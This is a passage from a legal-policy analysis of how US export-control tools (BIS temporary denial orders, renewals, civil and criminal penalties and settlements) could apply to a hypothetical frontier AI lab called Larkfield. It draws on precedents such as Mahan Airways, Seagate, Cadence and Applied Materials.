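If BIS waited until 13 July to file, Larkfield would have only 13 days to prepare its opposition. Larkfield could appeal at any time from 3 February, but an appeal does not suspend the order.

BIS can renew an order any number of times. Until August 2023, each renewal could last no more than 180 days. BIS then allowed renewals of up to a year for companies that show a pattern of "repeated, ongoing and/or continuous apparent violations". *Revisions of Temporary Denial Order Provisions To Allow for Extended Renewals* (Federal Register, 2023) explains that BIS cannot get the longer renewal just by showing that a future violation is likely. BIS must give specific facts about apparent violations since the order began, such as attempts to get around it. If these facts fall short, BIS can still obtain a renewal of up to 180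 days.

BIS had Russian and Belarusian airlines in mind, because they kept flying American-made aircraft in apparent defiance of its orders. A lab that obeyed its order would not fit that description. But the violations need only be "apparent", so BIS does not have to prove them in a full case first. A lab with thousands of servers might break an order several times by accident, and BIS and the lab could easily disagree about whether these accidents formed a pattern.

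### Quicksilver, Rapid Cut and US Prototype

On 7 June 2022, BIS denied the export privileges of three companies that shared an address in Wilmington, North Carolina: Quicksilver Manufacturing, Rapid Cut and US Prototype. According to the Federal Register (2023), BIS had evidence that they had sent technical designs to China for 3D printing without permission. BIS controlled some of the designs on national-security or missile-technology grounds. Others concerned submersible vessels and needed State Department approval.

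Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions imposed on three companies* explains that the printed parts came back to the American customers who had ordered them. The violation was the export of information, which makes the case more relevant to an AI lab than most denial orders are. A company can lose its export privileges for sending files abroad even if the finished product ends up in the United States.

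By the time BIS first sought to renew the order, in November 2022, investigators had found more American customers whose designs had gone to China, including designs for firearm components and space equipment. They suspected many other violations between 2017 and 2022. They also thought the companies had misinformed customers about what the rules covered. After the order took effect, a person in China with a Rapid Cut email address had told customers to cancel their orders and place them directly with a Chinese manufacturer. The companies replied that this person worked for the manufacturer, a separate firm that paid Rapid Cut commission. The assistant secretary renewed the order on 5 December.

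BIS asked for another renewal on 10 May 2023, arguing that its investigation was still under way, that it did not yet know the full extent of the misconduct, and that the companies had not submitted a final account of their past violations. The companies responded on 26 May. On 1 June, Assistant Secretary Matthew Axelrod renewed the order for another 180 days, finding that the violations had been "significant, deliberate and covert".

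But Axelrod also narrowed the order to items on the Commerce Control List, as BIS had recommended. EAR99 items were not involved in the violations under investigation. He credited the companies with improving their compliance and making a serious effort to disclose what they had done. The new term was due to end on 28 November 2023, almost eighteen months after the first order. Unless BIS renewed the order again, the companies would then regain their privileges without BIS having had to prove its case at a full hearing.

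The case is encouraging for an official seeking leverage because BIS could use an unfinished investigation as part of its argument for renewal and offer a narrower order in return for cooperation. But the evidence against the companies was strong and had grown since the first order, and BIS would need comparable evidence against a lab.

### Mahan Airways

Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, has been under a temporary denial order since March 2008. The initial evidence was that it had knowingly taken three American-made Boeing 747s to Iran without permission and was trying to obtain three more. By October 2025 BIS had renewed the order 34 times, according to the Federal Register (2025). Akin Gump's *New Updates for 02-Nov-2025* (2025) reports that the renewal that month was for one year. PRIA's *Feds Extend Export Ban* (2025), a regulatory tracker page that also lists later notices, includes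 another one-year renewal from 27 October 2026. That renewal is almost certainly Mahan's, because the notice concerns airlines and trading companies linked to Iran, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates.

BIS has easily found new grounds for renewal because Mahan keeps flying the planes. In January 2010, Mahan's chairman told a British court that the airline had 158,000 advance bookings for the 747s and would rather pay damages than ground them. Later renewals cite public flight-tracking data for routes such as Guangzhou to Tehran. BIS has also added people and companies it accused of helping Mahan to the order. Mahan did not oppose the 2025 renewal.

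Some of the other parties spent much less time under the order. BIS dropped the Balli Group, a British business it had named alongside Mahan, in September 2009. Balli settled the charges the following February, agreeing to a $15 million penalty and outside audits. BIS has meanwhile kept renewing orders against Russian airlines. In March 2026 the Federal Register (2026) published another renewal against Aviastar, which has been under an order since April 2022.

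A temporary order can therefore last for more than eighteen years, but only if the company keeps giving BIS reasons to renew it. Mahan can keep defying its order because most of its aircraft and staff are beyond the reach of US authorities. Larkfield would be reckless to do the same, because its offices, executives and main computers are in the United States.

### Whether ECRA grants the power

ECRA expressly allows temporary denial orders but describes them much more briefly than the previous law did. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, as amended in 1985, the Commerce Secretary could deny a person's export privileges without a hearing to prevent an imminent violation. Each order could last up to 60 days, a limit Congress raised to 180 in 1988. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* also required notice and a chance for a hearing before any renewal. The Act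 lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept its regulations in force under emergency powers until Congress passed ECRA in 2018 and repealed most of the old law.

The secretary's main authority under ECRA to issue temporary denial orders is in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, which allows orders "with respect to items, in any form" that are subject to ECRA's controls. The section lists this authority alongside powers to inspect, search, detain and seize. The *Additional authorities* section repeats it in nearly the same words. The penalties section makes it unlawful to do what a temporary denial order prohibits and describes these orders as a means to prevent imminent violations.

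None of these provisions sets a test, a time limit or a procedure for renewal. Those details come from BIS's regulation, which stayed in force after the law changed because a savings clause in the U.S. Code preserved existing export rules. BIS cites both the express grant of authority and the savings clause in its orders. It could also cite ECRA's general permission to issue orders and take other necessary action, but it has little reason to.

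BIS has the better argument that ECRA allows orders against a person. When Congress wrote ECRA, "temporary denial order" had meant an order against a person for 33 years, and Congress is unlikely to have kept the name for something quite different without saying so. A critic could still argue that the old Act covered orders against a person while ECRA refers to orders about items, so that, read literally, it lets BIS freeze a particular shipment of Larkfield's chips but not its whole foreign business. Larkfield would have a better chance with the words "subject to controls", since it could deny that they cover weights it may export without a licence.

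Larkfield might also argue that a long series of renewals amounts to a civil penalty. ECRA lists a ban on exporting among its civil penalties and allows those penalties only after notice and an opportunity for a formal hearing. BIS would answer that a temporary order prevents violations rather than punishing them, and that ECRA preserves other remedies. That answer is convincing for the first 180 days but less so after several years of renewals.

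The one-year renewals have a narrower legal basis. The savings clause protects rules that were in force on 13 August 2018, so it cannot support a provision that BIS added in 2023. The old Act capped each renewal at 180 days. BIS therefore has to justify one-year renewals under ECRA alone, and its best argument is that ECRA sets no maximum length.

### How a frontier lab differs

BIS had an easier task with the North Carolina companies and Apelsin than it would have with Larkfield. Their exports clearly needed licences, and investigators had evidence of concealment in both cases. Larkfield usually needs no licence for its weights, and its lawyers would probably tell BIS openly why they thought its activities were legal, so it would not look much like a smuggler even if they were wrong.

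In one respect, however, BIS could more easily justify an order against a lab that disagrees with it. BIS had to infer that Gordei would offend again, whereas Larkfield might announce that it intended to keep serving its foreign users. If BIS were right that answering their prompts was an unlicensed export, the next violation would be seconds away. Imminence would then be hard to dispute, and the argument would be almost entirely about whether the conduct was a violation.

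Larkfield could also remove the grounds for an order much faster than Mahan could. If the problem was the copy of its weights in Norway, Larkfield could delete it in an afternoon and invite BIS to check. BIS might reply, as it did to the North Carolina companies, that it was still investigating and did not know the full extent of the violations. This could well justify one renewal, since an audit of a large lab's servers and customer records might take longer than six months. A third or fourth would be harder to justify if Larkfield was cooperating and BIS was finding nothing new.

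Cooperation might also earn Larkfield a narrower order, like the one the North Carolina companies received. But those companies' business depended on designs on the Control List. If BIS limited Larkfield's order to listed items, the order would cover its advanced chips but not its weights, and the lab could resume updating its model in Norway.

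## What a denial order stops and what it leaves running

Suppose BIS signs a denial order against Larkfield, the imaginary lab, using the standard wording in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 764—Standard Terms of Orders Denying Export Privileges*. The order would stop most of Larkfield's work abroad and disrupt some of its work at home, but Larkfield could keep training models on its computers in Texas. Most of these effects depend on whether an item has left, or will leave, the United States.

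### The standard terms

The order first bars Larkfield itself from taking part, directly or indirectly, in any transaction involving goods, software or technology that are subject to the EAR and "exported or to be exported from the United States". The company may not apply for a licence or use one it already has. It may not buy, sell, use, store, move or finance these items, or benefit from anyone else's transactions in them. The ban also covers "any other activity subject to the EAR".

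The ban on benefiting matters for a lab that licenses its models. If a Norwegian cloud company already has a copy of Larkfield's weights and pays Larkfield a share of its sales, Larkfield would break the order by taking the money, even if it exported nothing that month.

The order then forbids everyone else, including foreign companies, to do five things with items subject to the EAR:

- export, reexport or transfer them within a foreign country to Larkfield or on its behalf
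- help Larkfield get ownership, possession or control of an item that has left or will leave the United States, for instance by financing the purchase
- acquire from Larkfield an item that has left the United States, or help someone else to do so
- obtain an item from Larkfield inside the United States while knowing, or having reason to know, that it will go abroad
- install, maintain, repair, modify or test Larkfield's equipment if it has left or will leave the country, or if the work involves using some other item that has

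Some of these bans apply to dealings inside the United States. If a Houston broker buys a used rack of servers from Larkfield for a customer in Dubai, the broker breaks the order before the rack leaves Texas.

| Activity | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering foreign users from Texas | Arguable | Whether any "software or technology" leaves the country |
| Answering users from Norway | Stopped | The weights there are an "exported" item |
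| Shipping servers abroad | Stopped | "Exported or to be exported" |
| Copying weights abroad to run them | Stopped | "Software or technology", listed or not |
| Storing an encrypted backup abroad | Untouched | BIS does not define this as an export |
| Using and servicing its own chips abroad | Stopped | "Using", "maintenance" and "repair" |
| Renting a provider's chips abroad | Stopped for Larkfield, arguable for the provider | "Possession, or control" |
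| Showing source code to foreign staff in San Francisco | Stopped | BIS defines this release as an export |
| Buying Taiwan-made chips for Texas | Untouched, with exceptions | The chips come into the United States |
| Renting cloud capacity in the United States | Untouched | Nothing leaves the United States |
| Training in Texas | Untouched | Nothing leaves the United States |

### Foreign customers

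The order bars Larkfield from answering customers' prompts that go to the data centre in Norway. The model weights there came from Texas and remain subject to the EAR, so Larkfield would be using an exported item to earn money. This is true even though Larkfield needed no licence to send the weights and sent them months before the order. American customers whose prompts go to Norway would lose service too.

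Larkfield could move these customers to its servers in Texas if it had room for them. The outcome would then depend on whether answering a prompt from abroad is an export. For ordinary questions, Larkfield has the stronger argument, which is that it is not.

A denial order does strengthen one of BIS's arguments. Under the ordinary rules, an official who treats a model's answer as technology has to connect it to a controlled item and show that the user's country requires a licence. A denial order also covers EAR99 technology, so the official can skip both steps. The definition of technology in BIS's *Part 772* includes information needed to repair an item. If Larkfield's model works out a new repair procedure for a German factory's packing machine, that answer might well count as technology. Answers that repeat published information would still fall outside the EAR.

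Computer code causes Larkfield more trouble. When its model writes a program in Texas and delivers it to a customer in Berlin, software has crossed the border. Normally this hardly matters, because the program is almost always EAR99. Under a denial order, BIS could call every delivery a violation. Larkfield would argue that the customer is the real author and exporter, as if the customer had typed the program into a word processor on a remote server. The argument is reasonable when the model completes a few lines, but weak when it works alone for hours and delivers a finished application.

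The same theory would threaten some of Larkfield's American business. A Seattle software company that uses the model to write a product for worldwide sale may be obtaining an item from Larkfield knowing that it will go abroad. The company could make the same argument about authorship, but might prefer to switch to another lab's model.

An official might also target the access keys that let business customers' software reach Larkfield's model. A December 2024 BIS rule gives a key that lets someone use a program the same export status as the program. The rule probably does not cover Larkfield's keys, because it ties a key's treatment to an export of the program itself, and Larkfield's program stays in Texas. If the rule did cover them, sending a new key to Berlin would be an export.

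### Servers and weights abroad

The order clearly stops Larkfield from shipping its two racks to Norway. It also stops a freight company from carrying them and an American supplier from sending replacements directly. Larkfield would need BIS's permission to sell the racks it already has in Norway, since the order forbids it to sell exported items and others to buy them.

The order also bars Larkfield from copying weights to Norway. Lawyers disagree about whether weights are technology or software, but the order covers both.

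Whether Larkfield can use equipment already in Norway is slightly less clear. Larkfield might argue that running machines it has owned for a year is not a "transaction." But the order lists "using" and "storing" among the forbidden acts, and Larkfield's customers pay for what the machines do. If the chips went straight from a Taiwanese factory to Norway, they may never have been exported from the United States, but the weights and code that run on them were. Larkfield could keep the hall running only with hardware and software that had both come from outside the United States.

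The hall would also be hard to maintain. No outside technician may repair chips that came from the United States. A technician may work on Larkfield's other machines, but not with an exported American testing tool or program. The landlord and the power company do not "service" the chips in the order's sense, so they can keep providing space and power while the racks sit idle. If Larkfield keeps running its model in defiance of the order, the landlord faces more legal risk, because BIS separately forbids anyone to store an item while knowing of a violation connected with it.

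#### Data centres that a cloud provider owns

Suppose instead that Larkfield rents chips in Norway from a cloud provider. If the chips came from the United States, Larkfield has to stop renting them, because the rental is a transaction involving exported items. The provider's position is less clear. It can keep maintaining its chips, because the ban on servicing applies only to equipment that Larkfield owns, possesses or controls, but it cannot help Larkfield acquire possession or control of them. If the provider reserves a cluster for Larkfield for three years and lets Larkfield's engineers administer it, Larkfield arguably controls the cluster. It would be much harder to argue that Larkfield controls machines it uses for a few hours and shares with many other customers.

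The provider can also limit its losses by renting the same chips to someone else. If Larkfield owns the hall, it keeps paying for equipment that it may neither use nor sell.

#### Encrypted copies

BIS does not treat sending or storing encrypted software or technology abroad as an export if four conditions hold. The material must be unclassified. It must stay encrypted from sender to recipient, with no third party holding the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a federal standard or be at least as effective. The owner must not intentionally store the material in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

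Larkfield could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Norway throughout the order. The backup would protect Larkfield against a fire in Texas, but Larkfield could not use the encrypted copy to answer prompts, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them.

A lawyer might try to stretch the exclusion further. BIS allows the sender and the recipient to be the same person, so Larkfield could send encrypted weights to its own servers in Norway, let the machines decrypt them automatically and claim that no export took place. This would be easier to argue if Larkfield owned the data hall, since a cloud provider might count as a third party with access to the key. BIS would answer that the exclusion covers sending, taking and storing, and that running a model to serve customers in Norway goes well beyond storage. BIS also forbids steps taken with intent to evade an order,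 and a company that adopted this scheme the day after receiving one would have trouble showing that it had another purpose.

### Foreign staff in the United States

The order reaches Larkfield's San Francisco office through deemed exports. Larkfield normally needs no licence to show its training code to its Indian and Chinese engineers, but under a denial order it would probably commit a violation each time it showed one of them a new file.

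The order probably covers a file shown on a screen in San Francisco, because BIS's definition of an export expressly includes releases inside the country. Larkfield could make the weaker argument that the order concerns items exported "from the United States" and that the file has not left.

BIS's definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens, permanent residents and any "protected individual" under immigration law. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives refugees and people granted asylum as examples. BIS does not count it as an export when one person in the United States passes technology to another who is not a foreign person, so Larkfield may show its code to a Chinese citizen with a green card but not to a Canadian on a temporary work visa. This applies only inside the United States. If Larkfield emails the code to an American employee in Oslo, it has exported the code.

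Larkfield could keep employing its foreign engineers. They could work with published software and use compiled programs, since showing someone object code is not a deemed export. They could also do fundamental research, which BIS leaves outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no proprietary restrictions. But a frontier lab keeps its training methods secret, so the research exclusion would rarely help with the run in Texas. Larkfield would have to keep these engineers away from the current code and find citizens or permanent residents to do their work.

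According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the June 2026 licence requirement for Anthropic also applied to foreign staff, but the company's other models stayed available. That requirement was not a denial order. A standard denial order would cover all of Larkfield's unpublished source code, including code for models it had not yet begun to train.

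### Chips made in Taiwan

Larkfield can probably keep buying Taiwan-made chips for its Texas cluster. A shipment from Taiwan to Texas is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, so the ban on sending items to Larkfield in those ways does not apply. The other bans on suppliers apply only if the chip has left the United States or will leave it.

Some chips do make that journey. If a factory in Arizona makes the silicon and sends it to Taiwan for packaging, the chip has left the United States, even if it later returns. Read literally, the order would stop a supplier from selling that chip to Larkfield, even for use in Texas. Larkfield would also have trouble if it designed its own chips, because sending the designs to a Taiwanese factory is an export of technology. An American contractor could not send them on Larkfield's behalf either.

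BIS might go further and argue that Larkfield benefits from earlier exports whenever it buys a chip that a Taiwanese factory made with American designs and machinery. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 764* (2010) exempted transactions in which the only items subject to the EAR were foreign goods made directly from American technology. That exemption would have helped Larkfield, but BIS has since removed it. Larkfield could still argue that this reading of "benefiting" would cover nearly every modern electronic device, which is surely more than BIS meant.

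The missing exemption matters more for chips bound for Norway. If the chips are subject to the EAR, shipping them from Taiwan to Norway is a reexport, and the supplier may not send them to Larkfield. Whether they are subject to the EAR depends on their American content, how the factory made them and where they are going.

### Training in Texas

Everything in Larkfield's Texas data centre is subject to the EAR, but the main ban applies only to items that have left or will leave the United States, so Larkfield can keep running its own chips there. It can also rent more chips from an American cloud provider, as long as the provider does not automatically move Larkfield's jobs or backups abroad.

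An official could not avoid this limit by calling training an "activity subject to the EAR". BIS uses that term for certain kinds of work by Americans in support of weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, and for activities that an order already prohibits. Training a commercial model is not in the first group, and putting it in the second would be circular, because the term would cover training only if the order already prohibited it.

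A better argument would rest on Larkfield's plans for the finished model. If the company intends to copy the model to Norway, the weights are arguably an item "to be exported", and Larkfield uses and stores them every day during training. Larkfield could weaken this argument by dropping the plan and recording that the model is for use in the United States only. Planning to send the weights abroad as soon as the order expired would be riskier, because the standard terms do not specify how soon an export must follow.

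Repairs are another weak point. Technicians may not use an item that has been abroad to work on Larkfield's machines, even in Texas. A strict reading would bar a spare part that had gone to Malaysia for refurbishment and come back. It might also bar a chip maker's routine software updates, if BIS counted a program as exported once any customer overseas had downloaded it. It is more natural to treat each copy as a separate item, so that a copy sent from California to Texas has not left the country. Otherwise the order would forbid American companies to install almost any widely sold software on Larkfield's computers.

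The order therefore affects the training run mainly through Larkfield's foreign engineers. The company could lose their work on the current code overnight, but it would keep its chips, electricity and other staff.

### Narrower and wider orders

BIS can make an order narrower than the standard terms, as it did when it limited the renewed order against the North Carolina companies to items on the Commerce Control List. A narrower order against Larkfield might let foreign engineers keep working, or let the company send security fixes to existing customers abroad. Larkfield cannot rely on licence exceptions, but BIS can permit a particular dealing in writing if Larkfield or the other company asks. BIS describes such permission as exceptional.

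Someone who wanted to stop training might ask for a wider order instead. The same rule describes a denial order as one that limits a company's exports or "restricts access by named persons to items subject to the EAR". The chips in Texas are subject to the EAR, so that phrase, taken alone, would seem to let BIS cut off Larkfield's domestic supply. But the rule then describes restrictions on exports, reexports, in-country transfers and the benefits of such dealings, and the only non-standard order it mentions is narrower. BIS would be relying on that phrase for a power that its standard terms do not include.

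BIS has a firmer basis for adding companies related to Larkfield. Until BIS adds the Norwegian subsidiary, it is not itself a denied company, though it may not act as a front. The North Carolina order also bound the companies' successors, agents and employees when they acted on the companies' behalf, according to the Federal Register notice. Once BIS adds the subsidiary, an American supplier may not ship it even ordinary goods such as an office chair.

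Other departments can add their own restrictions. According to BIS's account of related sanctions, the State Department may not license arms exports to a company under a denial order, and the Defense Department, among other agencies, may suspend a company from federal contracts over export violations. A suspension would affect Larkfield if it sold models to the military, since the denial order alone would still allow those sales inside the United States.

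### What suppliers and banks may refuse

Many companies would probably avoid Larkfield more than the order requires after finding its name on the Denied Persons List. BIS says on its page *The Denied Persons List* that it forbids only dealings that would violate the order's terms, but it tells companies that find a match in an export transaction to investigate further before going ahead. The page also still includes the foreign-made goods exemption that BIS has dropped from the current terms, so a supplier that relied on it could violate the order by mistake.

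Short summaries can make an order look broader than it is. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Privileges Denied for Attempted Export to Iran* says a denied person cannot take part in "any transaction subject to the Export Administration Regulations". A compliance officer who knows that every chip in Texas is subject to those regulations might conclude that nobody may sell Larkfield a chip. The order's full terms do not go that far, but the officer's employer may have thousands of other customers and little reason to risk selling to this one.

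The order forbids banks to finance Larkfield's purchase of items that have left or will leave the United States. A bank can lawfully lend Larkfield money for a building in Texas, but with a general credit line it cannot easily tell whether Larkfield is spending the money on electricity in Texas or servers in Norway. The bank could ask Larkfield to promise that none of the money will go towards exports, or it could freeze the credit line until the order ends. Similarly, a chip maker could sell to Larkfield in return for a written promise to keep the chips in the United States, or it could wait until its lawyers are sure that the promise is enough.

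Larkfield's customers might also pull back. After Commerce restricted the two Anthropic models in June 2026, Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies whose foreign employees could reach the models through other software consider disabling or rerouting those connections until they confirmed that access was lawful. It also advised businesses to prepare for controls on other frontier models. A customer that had followed this advice could leave Larkfield quickly, even if all its staff were American and the model it used ran in Texas.

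The largest suppliers would have the most reason to read the order closely, since a cloud provider that has built a data centre around Larkfield's business cannot easily replace that customer. The provider could ask BIS for an opinion on whether it may keep renting capacity to Larkfield in Texas. Under the standard terms the answer should be yes, but BIS could delay its reply.

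## Fines, settlements and suspended denial orders

BIS can fine Larkfield, the imaginary lab, with or without a denial order. Fines alone would probably give an official little leverage, because a large lab could pay and go on exporting. But some settlements also include a more serious threat, a suspended denial order that BIS can activate if the company breaks the terms.

### Civil and criminal penalties

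Under 50 U.S.C. 4819, the Commerce Secretary may impose civil penalties for each violation: fining a company, revoking a licence or prohibiting the company from exporting controlled items. ECRA caps the fine at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $300,000 is now $374,474 after adjustment for inflation, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. That figure dates from January 2025 but still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustments, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

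Revoking licences would hardly hurt Larkfield, because it needs very few. Its more common risk is breaking a rule without making an unlawful export. A company also violates ECRA if it attempts or assists a violation, fails to keep required records or misleads BIS. If Larkfield says in a licence application that its customer is Norwegian-owned, and a Chinese firm then buys the customer, Larkfield must tell BIS in writing as soon as it learns of the sale.

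Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, which the Justice Department prosecutes. ECRA allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. General federal sentencing law can allow a larger fine, up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. A convicted company also forfeits the gross proceeds of the violation and any property it used to commit it. Commerce can then bar the company from exporting for up to ten years, and can do the same after convictions for some other crimes, such as espionage or lying to federal officials.

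An honest disagreement about the law would protect Larkfield's executives better than it would protect the company. If the executives sincerely believed, on their lawyers' advice, that answering foreign prompts was not an export, prosecutors would struggle to prove wilfulness. BIS could still fine the company, because a civil fine generally does not require proof of wilfulness.

### Why a fine requires a hearing

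ECRA's hearing requirement covers all of these civil penalties, so BIS could not fine Larkfield even $1,000 without first offering it a hearing. The power to issue temporary denial orders is in a different section, which has no such requirement.

The usual justification for requiring a hearing before a fine but not before a temporary denial order is that a fine concerns something that has already happened, so BIS loses little by waiting while a judge hears both sides. If BIS had to hold a hearing before it could stop a shipment, the goods might reach Moscow before the hearing began. But this gives the company less protection against a temporary denial order, which would usually hurt it more than a fine.

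### From investigation to settlement

Suppose an internal audit finds that Larkfield's automatic updates sent model weights to Norway on twelve separate days after an is-informed letter had required a licence. Larkfield can disclose this to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement before investigators discover it. It would normally send a short notice, then a full account within 180 days. BIS might then close the matter, send a warning letter or seek a penalty, and it could refer the case to prosecutors.

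If BIS seeks a penalty, it usually sends the company a proposed charging letter listing each alleged violation. Most companies settle at this stage. When the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials settled in February 2026, it admitted the conduct and gave up its rights to a hearing, a refund and judicial review, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. The resulting order has the same force as a decision after a full hearing.

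If Larkfield refused to settle, BIS would issue a formal charging letter and Larkfield would have 30 days to answer. An administrative law judge would hear the case and recommend a decision to the head of BIS, who could accept, change or reject it.

BIS's penalty guidelines set a starting figure for fines of up to the value of the transaction in an ordinary case and up to the statutory maximum in an egregious one. Voluntary disclosure by the company halves either limit.

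BIS then adjusts the figure. Wilful or reckless conduct, managers' awareness of it, harm to the purposes of the controls and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation all count against a company. BIS also considers the company's size, its record and the quality of its compliance programme. It can reduce the fine if the company fixed the problem, cooperated exceptionally well or would probably have received a licence had it applied. Larkfield could argue that it would have received a licence for a Norwegian data centre with European customers, unless BIS had sent the letter because it did not want the weights to leave the country.

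After disclosing its conduct, the German engineering company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36.2 million, half of about $72.4 million in sales. BIS presented the case as an example of the benefits of coming forward. Bosch also became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

### How the count changes the maximum fine

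The maximum fine depends heavily on what BIS treats as one violation. Suppose Larkfield sells one-month subscriptions to a thousand foreign customers at $20 each, and BIS establishes that each sale needed a licence. If each sale counts as one violation, the fixed sum of $374,474 applies to each, because it is more than twice the $20 price. The maximum is then 1,000 × $374,474, or about $374.5 million, for sales worth $20,000.

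Suppose Larkfield signs a hundred contracts worth $10 million each to install its weights in foreign customers' data centres, and all of them needed licences. The maximum fine is twice the value of each contract, or $20 million, which comes to $2 billion for all hundred.

| Sales | What BIS counts as a violation | Violations | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 subscriptions at $20 | All the sales together | 1 | $374,474 |
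| | Each subscription | 1,000 | $374.5 million |
| | Each prompt, at 100 per customer | 100,000 | $37.4 billion |
| 100 contracts at $10 million | All the contracts together | 1 | $2 billion |
| | Each contract | 100 | $2 billion |
| | Each contract on each day of a year | 36,500 | $13.7 billion |

The number of violations affects the maximum fine only when each violation is worth less than $187,237, half the fixed sum. Above that level, the maximum is twice the total value, however BIS divides it. An official who wanted to threaten Larkfield with an enormous fine would therefore divide its business into very small units, and individual prompts are about the smallest available.

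BIS has not counted that way in its major cases. It charged Applied Materials with one violation per machine. In 2023 it fined the computer storage maker Seagate for alleged violations on 429 occasions involving about 7.4 million hard drives, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Orrick's *$300 Million Seagate Export Control Penalty Shows New, Aggressive China-Trade Enforcement* (2023) puts the number of unlawful sales at about 7,000. Charging each drive separately would have produced a maximum fine of more than $2 trillion.

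The closest precedent for an AI lab is the case of Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes how three customers kept downloading its software, over about five years, after BIS had put them on the Entity List. BIS charged one violation per customer. If it treated Larkfield the same way, the number of prompts would hardly matter. But BIS agreed to that count in a settlement, which does not bind it to count the same way in the next case.

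The fixed sum does affect fines in small cases. In April 2026 BIS fined Coastal PVA, a California manufacturer, $1.7 million over 18 sales of industrial brushes to Chinese companies on the Entity List. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) gives the sales' total value as $400,088. Twice that value is about $800,000, but 18 times the fixed sum is $6.7 million. BIS suspended the fine for a year because Coastal could not easily pay, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

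#### Valuing a copy of the weights

When Larkfield copies its weights to its own servers in Norway, nobody pays for them, so the value of the transaction is unclear. BIS's guidelines start with invoices and similar documents, then allow investigators to consider an item's market value or the company's gain. BIS does not need a sale to set a value. In the Cadence case, it put a value of about $9.9 million on equipment and software that the company had only lent.

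BIS could argue that the copy is worth whatever another company would pay for the model. If that were $5 billion, one unlicensed copy would carry a maximum fine of $10 billion. Larkfield would reply that it still owned the weights and had not transferred them to anyone, so only the fixed sum applied. BIS could also take a middle position and value the Norwegian copy at the revenue it had earned.

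#### Pressure for higher fines

David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that ECRA's fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He contrasted them with the maximum of about $1.2 million per violation for arms exports (Peters, 2026). A House bill would raise ECRA's fixed sum to the same level and let BIS fine a company four times the transaction value, according to *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025), from Self's office. If each sale counted as one violation, the maximum would become $1.2 billion for Larkfield's subscriptions and $4 billion for its contracts. Senators from both parties have introduced their own version, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* described legislation to raise fines as still pending in September 2026.

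BIS is already seeking larger penalties. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that export penalties had reached "new highs" and were eighteen times those of the Biden administration. They did not explain how they had measured this. Total fines can hardly have grown that much, since BIS fined Seagate $300 million under Biden.

### Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials

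| | Seagate, April 2023 | Cadence, July 2025 | Applied Materials, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Sold foreign-made hard drives to Huawei | Sold and lent chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | Sent chip-making machines to SMIC through South Korea |
| Violations | 429 | 61 | 56 |
| Value | More than $1.1 billion | $45.3 million, for 56 violations | $126.3 million |
| BIS fine | $300 million | $95.3 million | $252.5 million |
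| Fine as a share of value | About 27% | About 210% | 200% |
| Audits | Several years | Two | Two |
| Suspended denial order | Five years | None announced | Three years |

Seagate sold the hard drives to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, between August 2020 and September 2021. The drives were made abroad, but BIS had extended its controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. Seagate's competitors had stopped selling to Huawei. Compliance Week values the drives at more than $1.1 billion, so the maximum fine was twice that, or more than $2.2 billion. BIS settled for $300 million, which it estimated was more than double Seagate's profits from the sales, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty* (2023). AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* reports that Seagate could pay in quarterly instalments of $15 million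 over five years.

BIS called this its largest "standalone" administrative penalty. That category excludes the $1 billion that ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, agreed to pay in 2018.

Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied the National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List, through an account under another name. The account's address did not exist but closely matched one on the university's campus. In 2015 an employee told colleagues to be careful what they called the customer because the subject was "too sensitive". Cadence later transferred some of the same software and designs to a related company. The fine was more than twice the $45.3 million because the other five violations, and any small sales among the 56, raised the maximum.

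Cadence also agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to pay a criminal fine and forfeiture of nearly $118 million, according to DLA Piper (2025). Each department credited part of the other's penalty, and the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) page lists the total as more than $140.6 million. The plea agreement would also put Cadence on probation for three years, Tech Edition (2025) reports.

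The downloads in this case are a warning to labs that deliver software or weights over a network. Cadence had closed the three customers' accounts, but gaps in its systems let the customers keep downloading files. BIS charged the downloads as exports, even though most of the files were unusable without keys that Cadence never sent.

Applied Materials' settlement is apparently the largest of 2026. In September 2020, BIS sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for certain exports to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and that December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. Applied Materials began shipping partly built machines from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested them before sending them to China. Its trade staff thought the work in South Korea made the machines foreign goods, because they relied on a customs law test, "substantial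 transformation", that is not in the EAR.

BIS accepted that Applied Materials had misunderstood the law and still imposed the maximum fine, so Larkfield could not count on a sincere legal argument to keep its fine low. Nor could it safely ignore an is-informed letter, because BIS based one of the 56 charges on an attempted shipment in November 2020, when only the letter required a licence. But BIS had much stronger facts than it would have in a dispute over prompts, because Applied Materials shipped physical machines to a customer it knew was restricted. The Justice Department and the securities regulator closed their investigations without action, according to Supply Chain Dive.

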